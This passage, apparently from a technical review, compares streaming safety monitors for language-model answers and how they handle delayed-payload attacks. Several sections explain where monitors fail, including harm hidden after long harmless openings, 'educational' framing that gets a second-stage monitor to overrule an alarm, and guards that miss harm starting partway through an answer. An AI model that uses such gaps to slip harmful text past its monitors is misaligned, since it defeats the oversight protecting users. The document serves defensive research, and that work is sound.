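None of the studies discussed here varies the length of a frame while holding the payload fixed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant come closest to a fixed payload, but they add the same short apology every time. They also tested longer versions of whole answers, which changed win rates by less than 2.5 points, but lengthening the answers also reworded the harmful part. SingStreamBench adds background and disclaimers to existing harmful answers without comparing lengths. When researchers change the frame in the request, the model writes a new answer, so the payload changes too.

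The effect of a payload's style is just as uncertain. None of these studies tests a monitor on the same harmful steps written both as plain instructions and as dialogue, so it isn't clear whether style helps explain TrajGuard's late interventions on nested stories. Researchers could find out by placing both versions after openings of, say, 50, 200 and 800 tokens, and counting the harmful tokens each monitor needs before it fires. If the count was higher for dialogue at every length, the monitor would need more training on harmful fiction, along with harmless fiction to limit false alarms.

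## Can a monitor tell from a harmless opening that harm will follow?

A monitor trained for boundary detection should give a harmless opening a low score however the answer continues, while one trained for forecasting should give it a high score if harm is likely to follow. A company could use accurate forecasts to stop a delayed-payload attack during the story or lesson plan, before the user saw any of the payload. If the forecasts were inaccurate, the company would cut off harmless stories and lesson plans.

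### The case for forecasting

Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a forecasting monitor (unrelated to Alibaba's StreamGuardBench). For a prefix $r_{\le t}$ of an answer to the request $x$, it learns to predict

$$V(x, r_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde r}\big[\,\mathcal{O}(x,\; r_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde r)\,\big].$$

Here $\tilde r$ is a possible continuation, $\|$ joins it to the prefix, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for the finished answer. $V$ is the average score over continuations a language model might write.

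Kavumba and colleagues estimated $V$ for each training prefix by having four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families write four continuations each. They scored the 16 finished answers with Qwen3Guard and used the average score as the training target. The Qwen3Guard-Stream team also sampled continuations, but used them to locate a boundary. Unlike whole-answer labels, sampling gives every prefix its own estimate, even if no other training answer begins with that prefix.

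The targets are also attached to stretches of text rather than token positions, so the same targets can be used to train monitors that split text into tokens differently. A small Gemma monitor trained on targets made for Llama missed only 3.5% of the harmful answers in the timing test described next.

That test uses 813 harmful answers in which the Qwen Team marked the sentence where harm begins. An alarm is on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The table's last column shows false alarms on safe answers that use vocabulary similar to that of harmful ones.

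| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard 8B, trained on the average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard 8B, trained on the highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard 8B, trained on the lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream at about the same false-alarm rate. The comparison doesn't show that forecasting was the reason, because the two monitors also differ in their base models and training data. Kavumba and colleagues varied how they made the forecasting targets but did not train the same model on boundary labels.

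The test also provides little evidence about long openings, because the marked sentence comes first in 91% of the answers and only about 73 answers have any sentence before it. An alarm during a harmless opening would count as on time, so the test can't distinguish a good forecast from a premature stop.

The last two rows of the table use a more pessimistic and a more optimistic target. When the target is the highest score among the 16 continuations, one harmful continuation is enough to make a prefix look dangerous. The monitor then catches more harm in time but flags 50% more safe answers.

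The timing of StreamGuard's alarms also depends on which models write the continuations. When Llama 3 8B wrote them all, 93.8% of alarms came on time, compared with 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. StreamGuard therefore learns what a particular group of models would probably write next. A model under attack may be much more likely to continue a story harmfully than any model in that group.

### Do safe prefixes differ in what follows them?

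Forecasting can work only if some harmless openings lead to harm more often than others and the monitor can distinguish them. *SingProbe Technical Report* tests this. The Sing Team took 500 requests, each with the opening of an answer that its annotation had marked as safe. Of these, 350 came from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. The team recorded SingProbe's score at the last token of each opening, then had the monitored model, Ling-3.0-flash, write eight continuations. Another guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, judged the continuations.

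About 12% of the 4,000 continuations were unsafe. The share rose with SingProbe's score, from about 2% in the lowest band to 8%, 14%, 16%, 20% and 43% in the top five. Since all the prefixes were safe, the Sing Team concludes that the probe was not merely reacting to harmful text already there.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the probe could still have been reacting to the request, which also affects the activations it reads. The sample mixes requests from safe and unsafe examples, so a probe that detected only whether a request was dangerous would also produce a rising pattern. The team could have ruled this out by comparing different safe prefixes for the same request.

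The experiment also shows that a prefix's original continuation is a poor guide to what another model will write. At most about 17% of the new continuations of the 350 prefixes from unsafe examples were harmful, and that figure assumes that every harmful continuation followed one of these prefixes. Labeling each prefix by its whole original answer would have marked all 350 as unsafe.

A second experiment does compare several continuations of the same request and prefix. The Sing Team picked 16 starting points from which three to five of the eight original continuations had been unsafe. From each, the model wrote 24 different branches of 64 tokens, 384 in total. SingProbe scored every branch at its end, and the model then continued each one eight times. About 76% of these continuations were unsafe. When the team discarded the higher-scoring half of the branches, the rate among the rest fell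 to 53%. Discarding branches at random left it at about 76%.

These two rates imply that about 99% of the continuations from the discarded half were unsafe. A branch whose continuations are almost always unsafe has probably begun to comply already, and may contain harmful text. Since the probe read each branch only after 64 new tokens, it may often have been detecting harm that was already there instead of predicting harm to come.

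The Sing Team also calculated the best possible result by discarding the branches that had actually turned out worst. Discarding half of the branches this way gave 53%, the same as the probe. But about half the branches nearly always end badly, so a method only has to recognise those to match the best result. The probe did worse at ranking the others. When the team used it to discard 90% of the branches, the remaining continuations were still unsafe 22% of the time, while the best possible choice brought the rate close to zero.

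Sixteen hand-picked starting points are also too few to show how pruning would work in general. The original continuations from these points were unsafe 38% to 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the branches. One possible reason is that the team kept only distinct pieces of text, so several identical refusals would have counted once. Both experiments also rely on an automatic judge, whose labels the team says may be wrong.

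The Sing Team reports false alarms from ordinary monitoring. On five collections of mathematics, programming and general questions, SingProbe flagged 0.01% of the answers by Ling-3.0-flash and 0.04% of those by the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny. Few answers to such questions look like the opening of an attack, and the team did not measure how many safe answers would be stopped if the monitor acted on forecasts of harm. It grouped the forecasts by score, not by the length of the opening, so the effect of a long opening on the forecasts is unknown.

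### Forecasting from the words a model nearly chose

An answer's text shows only the token the model picked at each step. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the probabilities of the other candidate tokens. If a model begins with "Sure" but gave "Sorry" almost the same probability, it was close to refusing, which a monitor that reads only the text can't detect.

For each of the first few steps, ProbGuard takes the 50 most likely tokens and represents each as a vector from its own vocabulary. It then averages the vectors, weighting each by its token's probability:

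$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar p_{i,j}\, e_{i,j}.$$

Here $e_{i,j}$ is the vector for candidate $j$ at step $i$, and $\bar p_{i,j}$ is its probability, rescaled so that the 50 probabilities add up to 1. ProbGuard takes these averages and the request as input. It needs the writing model's token probabilities but not its activations, so the same monitor can work with different models.

The monitor is trained to predict the share of 16 sampled continuations that a judge model labels unsafe. If 6 are unsafe, the share is 0.375. Huang and colleagues measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the prediction and this share. They also report *expected calibration error*, which groups the predictions into ten bands and compares the average prediction in each band with the average share.

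On one of the nine combinations of model and dataset, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.014 and a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.115 and 0.098 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the strongest rival on that combination. Across all nine, ProbGuard's average Brier score was about 80% lower than that of the best alternative. The target is uncertain because it is a share estimated from 16 continuations. If the true chance of harm is 50%, sampling alone adds about 0.016 to the Brier score of a perfect forecast, so some of ProbGuard's remaining error may be noise in the target.

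The size of ProbGuard's lead partly reflects the choice of target. Suppose 60% of the continuations of a harmless ten-token prefix turn harmful. A boundary detector correctly scores the prefix 0 because the text so far is harmless, but measured against a target of 0.6, its squared error is 0.36. The results therefore show that ProbGuard forecasts better than monitors mostly trained for another task.

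Huang and colleagues used ProbGuard's forecasts to stop answers, and the first ten steps were enough to keep the success rate of six jailbreaks at or below 1%. The attacks started from harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. A monitor that stopped every answer would bring the rate to zero, so this result isn't evidence that ProbGuard can pick out the answers that would turn harmful. The calibration results don't settle this either, because Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful requests, and a score that is accurate for these may be too high for ordinary ones.

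ProbGuard's tests cover prefixes of 5 to 20 tokens. In a delayed-payload attack, those tokens may contain only the first sentence of a story, before the model has to choose between complying and refusing. ProbGuard would then have to base its forecast mainly on the request. The training targets could also miss delayed harm, because each sampled continuation ends after at most 512 tokens. If the payload came later than that, the judge would score only harmless text and the target would be too low.

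### Sixteen tokens of warning

A monitor could instead try to predict only whether harm is about to begin. *AERIC* (2026) describes a probe that does this for harm that is implicit, such as dangerous advice in a supportive tone. If $o$ is the onset, the training label for its main component is

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 \le o - t \le 16, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier 400-token example, with the onset at token 301, only tokens 285 to 301 are labelled 1. The first 284 tokens count as safe even though the answer will turn harmful. This task is easier to justify than forecasting from the first sentence, because the end of an opening may contain a transition or a promise of what comes next. The label returns to 0 after the onset, so this component alone would not learn to recognise the payload.

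Two other components help to correct the score. One recognises safe and supportive answers, and its score counts against an alarm. The other learns from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request. If $h_t$ is the model's activation vector at token $t$ and $p$ a summary of its activations on the request, this component's score is

$$r_t = w^\top(h_t - p) + b.$$

Training pushes the unsafe answer's score above the safe one's. Both answers have the same $p$, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the component has to learn from differences between the answers. This guards against the prompt shortcut during training. But when the probe is in use, $p$ still shifts the score by an amount that depends on the request, and the paired training does nothing to make that amount correct.

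The complete probe has 387 trainable parameters. Using activations from Qwen3-8B, it ranked unsafe answers above safe ones with an AUC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a collection of risky conversations, and 0.858 on a collection of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B scored 0.683 and 0.822. These figures use the probe's smoothed score at the end of each finished answer, so they don't measure how well it forecasts harm. The forecasting component alone scored 0.684 on DiaSafety and 0.687 on harmful advice. Most of the improvement on harmful advice came from the component that recognises safe answers.

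A second test measured how early the monitors fired. On direct requests from HarmBench, the probe fired within the first 64 tokens in 64% of cases when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and in 47% when a Gemma model did. On SocialHarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the figures were 68% and 74%. Qwen3Guard-Stream fired in 7% to 33% of cases. However, the two monitors ran under different conditions. *AERIC* sets the probe's threshold to let it fire on up to 10% of safe answers in a calibration set, while Qwen3Guard-Stream kept its usual rule. On that calibration set, tightening the limit to 5% reduced the share of harmful Qwen3-8B answers caught within 16 tokens from 90% to 77%.

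The 10% limit applies to the calibration answers, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the two collections in the timing test. Both collections contain only harmful requests, and an alarm counts whether or not the answer was about to become harmful. Of the alarms that came within 64 tokens, between 74% and 93% came within the first eight. These early alarms could be good forecasts, but a monitor that judged the request would also produce them.

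The test provides little evidence about benign openings. The answers stopped at 128 tokens, and the model was told to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers, which are two common kinds of opening.

### Using a forecast to overrule an alarm

FreoStream, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, uses forecasting to let more answers continue. A small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream first checks each token. If it flags one, a second copy of the model, with extra training, summarises how the answer will probably continue, then reasons about whether the whole answer would be safe and classifies it. FreoStream blocks the answer only if both copies classify it as unsafe. In the earlier example, where a monitor stops at "overdose", the second copy could predict that the sentence is about prevention and let the answer continue.

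Wang and colleagues created training examples by cutting off answers at the point where a larger Qwen3Guard-Stream had raised an alarm. GPT-4o predicted the rest of each answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed predictions that didn't match what actually followed. The researchers also trained the first copy further on token labels. They tested each change separately on answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5 judging the results:

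| Monitor | GPT-4o, attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o, harmless requests refused | DeepSeek-R1, attacks that succeeded | DeepSeek-R1, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| Further training only | 12.0% | 28.7% | 6.5% | 20.9% |
| Forecasting only | 17.1% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Both (FreoStream) | 12.5% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |

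Forecasting accounts for nearly all of the reduction in refusals but almost none of the reduction in successful attacks. With GPT-4o, adding forecasting to the improved detector let slightly more attacks through. This is expected, because the second copy makes its forecast only after the first raises an alarm, and it can only cancel that alarm, so it can't catch a payload the first copy missed.

Of the five papers, the one by Wang and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on false alarms, because it uses four collections of harmless requests that guards often refuse. It doesn't show that a forecast can reveal a late payload in advance. Its appendix describes an attack that gets a model to write harmless text and then uses that text to obtain a harmful continuation, but the reported results cover four other attacks. Wang and colleagues leave tests on longer contexts to future work.

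In their case study, a user asks for a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud, for educational purposes. The first copy raises an alarm, and the second overrules it because the purpose is educational. That verdict may have been right, but an attack framed as teaching could mislead the monitor in the same way. When the alarm is correct, waiting for the second verdict may also increase leakage, because the model keeps writing while the second copy produces up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

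### When to stop an answer on a forecast

When an opening looks like any other story, a forecast's main advantage is that it can also use the request and the activations of the model writing the answer. The request, the text so far and the model's parameters fully determine those activations, but the activations may still show what this particular model tends to do next. A monitor that reads only text has to infer that from how other models behave. Neither approach can determine the outcome of random choices the model hasn't made yet.

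A monitor can reasonably base its forecast on the request. If 40% of a model's answers to a request turn harmful, 0.40 is the best forecast until the text of the answer provides more evidence. But a monitor that stops answers at this score also stops the 60% that are safe, which brings back the prompt shortcut. If the answers in a matched pair share an opening, a monitor that acts before they diverge has to stop both or neither.

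Training can strengthen this reliance. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe requests, because all the harmful answers in their data respond to such requests. StreamGuard therefore had no training examples that paired a harmless request with a dangerous forecast, so it is less likely to help with harmless requests like the pesticide question.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast leads to many false alarms if a company acts on moderate scores, since 57% of the answers with a forecast of 0.43 would have stayed safe. The share of false alarms also depends on how common harmful answers are. In SingProbe's experiment, the odds of harm in the highest band were 5.5 times the odds in the whole sample. If only one answer in 1,000 turned harmful in ordinary use and the band were equally informative there, about 0.55% of the answers in it would turn harmful. Stopping every answer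 in the band would then interrupt about 180 safe answers for each harmful one.

The company can also wait and rely on boundary detection once the payload starts. Let $V$ be the forecast, $F$ the cost of stopping a safe answer, $H$ the cost of letting a payload through and $m$ the chance that the later check fails. Ignoring leakage and later false alarms, stopping now costs less on average than waiting if

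$$(1-V)F < VmH, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{H}{F} > \frac{1-V}{Vm}.$$

With $V = 0.43$ and no later check ($m = 1$), stopping is worthwhile if a payload does at least 1.3 times as much damage as a false alarm. If a later check misses only 5% of payloads ($m = 0.05$), the ratio has to exceed about 27. With the same check and the ordinary-use forecast of $V = 0.0055$, the ratio has to exceed about 3,600.

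Some companies might accept even the last ratio for instructions that could help someone kill many people. For less serious harms, waiting would usually be better if the later check is reliable. But a long opening may also make the later check less reliable, which raises $m$ and strengthens the case for stopping early. None of the five papers reports forecasts separately for openings of several hundred tokens, so a company can't yet tell how useful its forecasts would be for openings that long.

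## What catches a late payload, and what does it cost?

A company has three main defences against late payloads. It can train its monitor on answers that turn harmful partway through, hold text back until the monitor has checked it, or check each answer again once it is complete. These defences address different parts of the problem, so a company can combine them.

### Training on late harm

Lenin and colleagues built their corrective training set from the mistakes of the first HaloGuard 2.0 guard, which had mostly judged requests instead of answers. They collected errors from their own development data and from the six public benchmarks on which they report results. They reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version and judged two-thirds to be real mistakes. Many of the rest came from wrong benchmark labels or differences in policy. They sorted the real mistakes by type, such as false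 alarms caused by the request and failures to flag answers that refuse before complying, and generated new answers for each type.

Two earlier attempts failed, one because the new safe answers had no harmful counterparts and the other because a different model wrote the counterparts. The final set of 106,043 answers avoids both mistakes, and a separate judge model checks the labels of every pair. About half of the harmful answers begin with a safe passage.

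Training a copy of the first guard on this set took about an hour on two H100 data-centre graphics processors. In one early round, however, this correction lowered the guard's F1 on the benchmarks from 72.8 to 69.1. Retraining from scratch on both sets together gave 70.7. Lenin and colleagues explain that the corrected guard's scores fell into a narrower range, so no single threshold separated safe from harmful answers as well as before.

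Their solution was to average the two guards, parameter by parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{first}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{corrected}}.$$

Averaging of this kind often works when one network is a further-trained copy of the other, as here. The released guard's F1 was 83.6, and it made fewer errors of both kinds on most of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Safe answers flagged, first guard | Safe answers flagged, released guard | Harmful answers missed, first guard | Harmful answers missed, released guard |
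|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5% | 17.7% | 31.2% | 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 26.0% | 18.3% | 32.5% | 19.4% |
| XSTest | 14.1% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% | 4.9% | 28.7% | 30.1% |
| All answers together | 23.0% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.5% |

WildGuardTest is the exception. The released guard missed 30.1% of the harmful answers in that test set (about 85 of 282), slightly more than the first guard, so its improvement there came entirely from fewer false alarms. The two guards use different thresholds, which may explain part of the shift.

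The gain from 72.8 to 83.6 probably overstates what the method would achieve elsewhere, because the corrective answers target mistakes the guard made on these same benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues kept copies and near-copies of the test answers out of the training set, which prevents memorisation, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of answer that the benchmarks contain. Their held-out score of 83.3 doesn't address this, because they held out data only when choosing the thresholds.

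### The price of averaging

Benchmark F1 is also a poor measure of how well a guard catches late payloads, because most benchmark answers are harmful early. In an earlier round, Lenin and colleagues compared the equal average with the corrected guard alone on harmful answers that start safely:

| | Onsets caught partway through an answer | F1 on the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 47.6% | 81.0 |
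| Corrected guard alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

The average gained 4.7 points of F1 but caught 25 percentage points fewer of the late onsets that the corrective training was meant to detect. It missed more than half of them. The corrected guard in this comparison did better on the benchmarks than the one that scored 69.1, so results evidently varied between attempts.

The 72.6% may be too high, since the same pipeline produced the test answers and the corrective training data. Lenin and colleagues give no onset figure for the released guard, but they say averaging makes it somewhat worse at detecting harm partway through answers. They suggest that a company that cares more about early detection than overall F1 could give the corrected guard more weight in the average. That seems the better choice for delayed-payload attacks, provided the company first measures the extra false alarms on its own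 traffic.

SentGuard provides separate evidence that training on unfinished answers makes alarms come sooner. Yu and colleagues trained one version on complete conversations only and another on both complete and cut-off ones. On StreamSafe, the first version flagged 67% of harmful answers within two chunks of text (about 20 tokens), and the second flagged 90%. After four chunks the figures were 91% and 96%, so the extra training mostly made alarms earlier, in some cases perhaps early enough to come before the harm.

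New attacks will still produce openings that aren't in the training data, so Lenin and colleagues run a weekly competition in which people attack a system with guards on both requests and answers. They track several attack types separately, including long harmless openings and refusals followed by compliance. When an attack gets past the answer guard, they mark where the answer turns harmful and add the attack to the next training set, along with a safe answer to the same request.

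### SentGuard's buffer

Even a well-trained monitor usually needs some harmful text before it can flag a response, and a buffer keeps that text from reaching the user. SentGuard's buffer holds each chunk of about ten tokens until the guard has checked it, and the model writes the next chunk during the check.

Checking each chunk of an answer while the model writes the next one removes most of the delay. Yu and colleagues simulated answers of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. If the model stopped for every check, the answer would finish 576 milliseconds late. With parallel checks, it finishes only 36 milliseconds late at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because each check ends before the next chunk does. At 320 tokens per second, the checks fall slightly behind the writing, and the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

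These figures measure when the answer finishes. The user notices the buffer more at the start, because nothing appears until the first chunk is written and checked. At 40 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write, so with the check included, the first words appear after about 286 milliseconds.

The buffer also works only if the software checks each chunk before releasing it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a simple filter that does this. It looks for pairs of fixed text patterns and withholds the chunk that completes a pair. In 101,653 test cases, it made the same decisions as a filter that rescanned the whole text at every step. Frost presents it as a backstop because fixed patterns don't match paraphrases. The filter also can't take back the first pattern of a pair, which may have appeared on screen several paragraphs earlier. A monitor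 that flags a harmful procedure only at its third step has the same problem unless the buffer still holds the first two steps.

### How much text still leaks?

Suppose the display runs $b$ tokens behind the monitor, and the monitor fires once the model has written $d$ harmful tokens. The number of harmful tokens the user has seen is then

$$L = \max(0,\; d - b).$$

A monitor that fires after 30 harmful tokens leaks 30 of them without a buffer, 10 with a 20-token buffer and none with a 30-token buffer. If it never fires, the whole payload gets through, however long the buffer is. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) similarly counts the harmful video frames a viewer has seen by the time the guard acts. Both measures are zero if the guard acts at or before the onset of harm, even if the alarm was premature. Alarms were often premature with the two monitors that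 Fang and colleagues tested on text.

The formula assumes the display waits for each verdict. If the text appears on a fixed timer, the tokens the model writes during a check add to $d$. At 100 tokens per second, a 36-millisecond check adds about four tokens.

A buffer of $b$ tokens delays the first word by $b/v$ seconds when the model writes $v$ tokens per second. At 40 tokens per second, a 20-token buffer causes a delay of half a second, while holding back a complete 600-token answer would cause a delay of 15 seconds. A fixed buffer doesn't slow the rest of the answer, and the company can release the last $b$ tokens as soon as the monitor has cleared them.

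Choosing $b$ requires measurements of $d$. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) measured $d$ for three monitors, including their own, ToRA, which reuses most of the writing model's computation. They used the 813 harmful answers in which the Qwen Team had marked the first unsafe sentence, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5%, or at most 1%, of a set of safe answers.

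| Monitor | Caught, 5% limit | Median delay, 5% limit | Caught, 1% limit | Median delay, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

With the 1% limit, a 17-token buffer would prevent leakage in about half of the answers that Qwen3Guard-Stream catches, or about 30% of all harmful ones. If the buffer is only as long as the median delay, the slower half of the alarms still come too late, so a company should set $b$ based on the slow cases.

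Missed answers matter more than slow alarms here. As an illustration, suppose that every payload has 100 tokens and that Qwen3Guard-Stream catches each detected one after its median delay. Average leakage per harmful answer under the 1% limit is then

$$0.61 \times 17 + 0.39 \times 100 \approx 49$$

tokens. A 17-token buffer reduces this to 39, and all of the remaining leakage comes from payloads the monitor never caught. Under the 5% limit, the average is about 21 tokens without a buffer and 15 with one. Tolerating more false alarms therefore reduces leakage much more than the buffer does, but the company may interrupt up to five times as many safe answers.

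The timing test by Kavumba and colleagues, which used the same 813 answers, suggests a larger role for buffers. A display that held back each sentence until StreamGuard cleared it would have shown no harmful text in the 92.6% of cases where StreamGuard's alarm was on time.

Few of the answers in either set of measurements have long openings, so both sets provide little evidence about them. If opening with a story or lesson plan slows a monitor down, $d$ will be larger than in these tests, and a buffer chosen from them will be too short.

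A company could also set the length of the buffer according to how risky the request looks. A risky request is a bad reason to stop an answer, but a reasonable one to hold back 50 tokens instead of 10. If the suspicion is wrong, the user still gets the whole answer, about a second later at 40 tokens per second.

### Checking the complete answer

A full-response classifier sees the payload in context and has only one chance to raise a false alarm. This makes it somewhat more accurate than a streaming monitor of the same size. The Qwen Team makes both kinds. On the six benchmarks used for HaloGuard 2.0, the average F1 scores are:

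| Size of Qwen3Guard | Complete answer | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| 4 billion | 83.6 | 81.0 |
| 8 billion | 83.6 | 80.4 |

On the eight benchmarks in *SingProbe Technical Report*, checking the complete answer beats checking it as it streams by only 1.2 points at the largest size. HaloGuard 2.0 matches the best full-response scores in the table while streaming, but its corrective training used errors from these benchmarks. Most of the benchmark answers turn harmful early, so checking the complete answer could help more with late payloads.

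A second check also can't catch everything the first one missed, because guards tend to make similar mistakes, as Karne found when combining seven of them. If a second classifier caught half of the 85 harmful answers that HaloGuard 2.0 missed on WildGuardTest, about 42 would still get through. If the company had streamed the answers, users would already have read the ones the second classifier caught.

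Once the text has appeared on screen, the user may have read or copied it, and the company can't undo that. It can still remove the answer from the conversation, so that the user can't return to it and the model doesn't build on it in the next turn. Streaming video has a similar problem. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* points out that the generator's stored state already contains the harmful chunk, which makes later chunks more likely to resemble it. The company can also refuse follow-up requests, send the exchange to a human reviewer and use it to train the next monitor.

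If a buffer still holds the last 20 tokens when the classifier flags the answer, the company can withhold those too. This rarely helps much, since 20 tokens are a small part of most payloads.

The complete answer is more useful for settling a doubtful alarm. Wang and colleagues use a second model's forecast for this, but a company could let the writing model finish its answer out of the user's sight. When the streaming monitor fires, the display would freeze, and a full-response classifier would decide whether to release the rest. A false alarm during a harmless lesson plan would then delay the answer instead of ending it. If the alarm came 100 tokens into a 600-token answer, the delay would last about 12.5 seconds at 40 tokens per second. The classifier would also release some payloads that the monitor had correctly caught, so this arrangement is better suited to alarms with moderate monitor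 scores than to those with very high ones.

### Running costs

Published running costs are hard to compare because developers measure different things:

| Monitor | Added cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.37 ms of processor time per token | 64 answers at once on one H100 |
| SingProbe | 0.18–0.45% more time per token | 1 to 32 requests at once, Ling-3.0-flash |
| SingProbe | 1.2–1.7% more time per token | One user, Qwen3-0.6B |
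| ToRA | 2.8–4.0% more time per token | One user, Qwen3-0.6B |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 84–89% more time per token | One user, Qwen3-0.6B |
| SentGuard with its buffer | 36 ms per answer | Simulated 160-token answers, up to 160 tokens per second |

HaloGuard 2.0 takes 23.7 milliseconds to score one token in each of 64 answers at once. That averages 0.37 milliseconds per token, but each answer waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its verdict. The guard scores one token while the model writes the next, so it adds no delay as long as the model writes fewer than about 42 tokens per second per answer. It would fall behind a faster model, although Lenin and colleagues expect that standard optimisations they didn't apply would reduce the scoring time, at least for single answers.

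The larger expense is hardware. One H100 running HaloGuard 2.0 handles about 2,700 tokens per second. A service writing 10,000 answers at once, at 40 tokens per second each, would need roughly 148 H100s for the guard alone. A probe avoids most of this expense. The Sing Team measured an overhead below 0.5% for SingProbe at every traffic level they tested, with requests of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024.

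A separate guard adds an especially large delay on a personal computer. With a single user, the processor spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and a guard adds a second set to read. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that a guard as large as the writing model nearly doubled the time per token and needed about 2 GiB of extra memory. The relative slowdown would be smaller with a larger writing model. ToRA instead runs the check through the upper half of the writing model, with small trained adjustments. The processor reads the shared weights once for both tasks, and the check needs only 9.3 MiB of extra memory.

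In their test, SingProbe added the least overhead but caught the fewest harmful answers, although it had clearly beaten Qwen3Guard-Stream on SingStreamBench. The model that wrote the answers in this test was much smaller than Ling-3.0-flash. The test labels came from the Qwen Team, and ToRA learned from Qwen3Guard-Stream where harmful content begins, so this comparison probably favours Qwen3Guard-Stream and ToRA, much as SingStreamBench favours SingProbe.

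### Matching the defence to the product

A chat company that runs its own model can attach a probe and hold back a short stretch of text, which adds little computation and perhaps half a second of delay at the start. A company that rents its model usually needs a separate guard that reads text. A sentence buffer suits this guard because the guard then runs once per sentence instead of once per token.

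When software drafts emails, writes files or processes documents overnight, nobody is watching the words appear. Holding back the complete answer then causes almost no inconvenience, and a full-response classifier can block a late payload before anyone reads it. A streaming monitor would still save computing time by stopping harmful answers early. Holding back the complete answer can also make sense in live chat for the most dangerous subjects, where a company may prefer a 15-second wait to leaking any harmful text.

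Training on late harm is useful in all of these products except those that rely only on a full-response classifier. It matters most where a long buffer isn't acceptable, because the monitor has to detect the payload within its first few words. A company that buys a guard instead of training one should ask how often the guard catches harm that begins partway through an answer, and how many tokens it needs to do so, because neither figure can be worked out from its benchmark F1 score.
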